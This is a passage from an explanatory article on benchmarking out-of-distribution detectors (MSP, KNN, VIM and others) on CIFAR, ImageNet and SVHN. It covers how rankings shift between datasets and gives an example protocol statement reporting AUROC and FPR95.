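Average rank, the basis of many statistical tests, is also odd in that it depends on which other detectors are included. On the four far datasets, VIM and KNN have average ranks of 1.25 and 1.75 when compared only with each other. Adding the energy detector, which narrowly beats KNN on MNIST, worsens KNN's average rank to 2.0 and leaves VIM's at 1.25.

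### No single winner

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 40 methods they compared is consistently best. Among the detectors that need no special training, a different one scores best in each of the four CIFAR columns below (shown in bold).

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| KNN | **0.906** | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
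| VIM | 0.887 | **0.935** | 0.750 | 0.817 |
| Largest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | **0.811** | 0.797 |
| RMDS | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | **0.829** |

On near outliers, VIM is slightly better than MSP on CIFAR-10 but 0.053 worse on CIFAR-100. The largest-logit detector ranks below MSP on CIFAR-10 but first on CIFAR-100. Methods that change the training are no more consistent. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, is 0.047 better than MSP on near outliers for CIFAR-10 but 0.038 worse for CIFAR-100.

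Some of these wins depend on one dataset. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the CIFAR-100 results by outlier dataset. On near outliers, the largest-logit detector beats KNN on CIFAR-10 (0.792 against 0.770) but loses on Tiny ImageNet (0.829 against 0.833). On SVHN, it also loses (0.817 against 0.842). A researcher who replaced CIFAR-10 with another dataset like Tiny ImageNet could easily have named a different winner for near outliers.

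KNN seems the safest choice for the two CIFAR datasets, since it ranks first or second in three of the four columns among detectors that need no special training. But on the thousand-class ImageNet it scores 0.711 on near outliers, below MSP's 0.760.

### A protocol statement for CIFAR-10 against SVHN

A short statement next to the result would resolve most of the ambiguities above. The example below describes a comparison of KNN with MSP that uses the procedure of Zhang and colleagues and the results in *Neuron Activation Coverage*.

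| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| In-distribution dataset | CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images |
| Test images | 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the SVHN outliers |
| Network and training | ResNet-18, 100 passes over the data, ordinary classification loss |
| Training outliers | None |
| Tuning images | 1,000 other CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out categories |
| What the tuning images decide | The number of neighbours for KNN and the choice of checkpoint. MSP has no settings |
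| Contact with SVHN before the test | None |
| In-distribution images that count | All, including misclassified ones |
| Runs | Three networks, both detectors on each |
| AUROC | KNN 0.927 ± 0.003, MSP 0.915 ± 0.004 |
| FPR95, outliers as positives | KNN 0.226 ± 0.013, MSP 0.258 ± 0.016 |

These entries support the claim that KNN, tuned without SVHN, separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN better than MSP on ResNet-18 networks trained this way. The AUROC gap of 0.012 is about four standard errors. The FPR95 gap of 0.032 is 2.7 standard errors, which is weaker evidence with only three runs.

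The claim doesn't extend to deeper networks, since KNN's average AUROC on this pair was well below MSP's in the ten-seed experiment. The results also don't show how many SVHN images either detector would miss at a threshold set on CIFAR-10 alone, because that requires FPR95 under the other convention.
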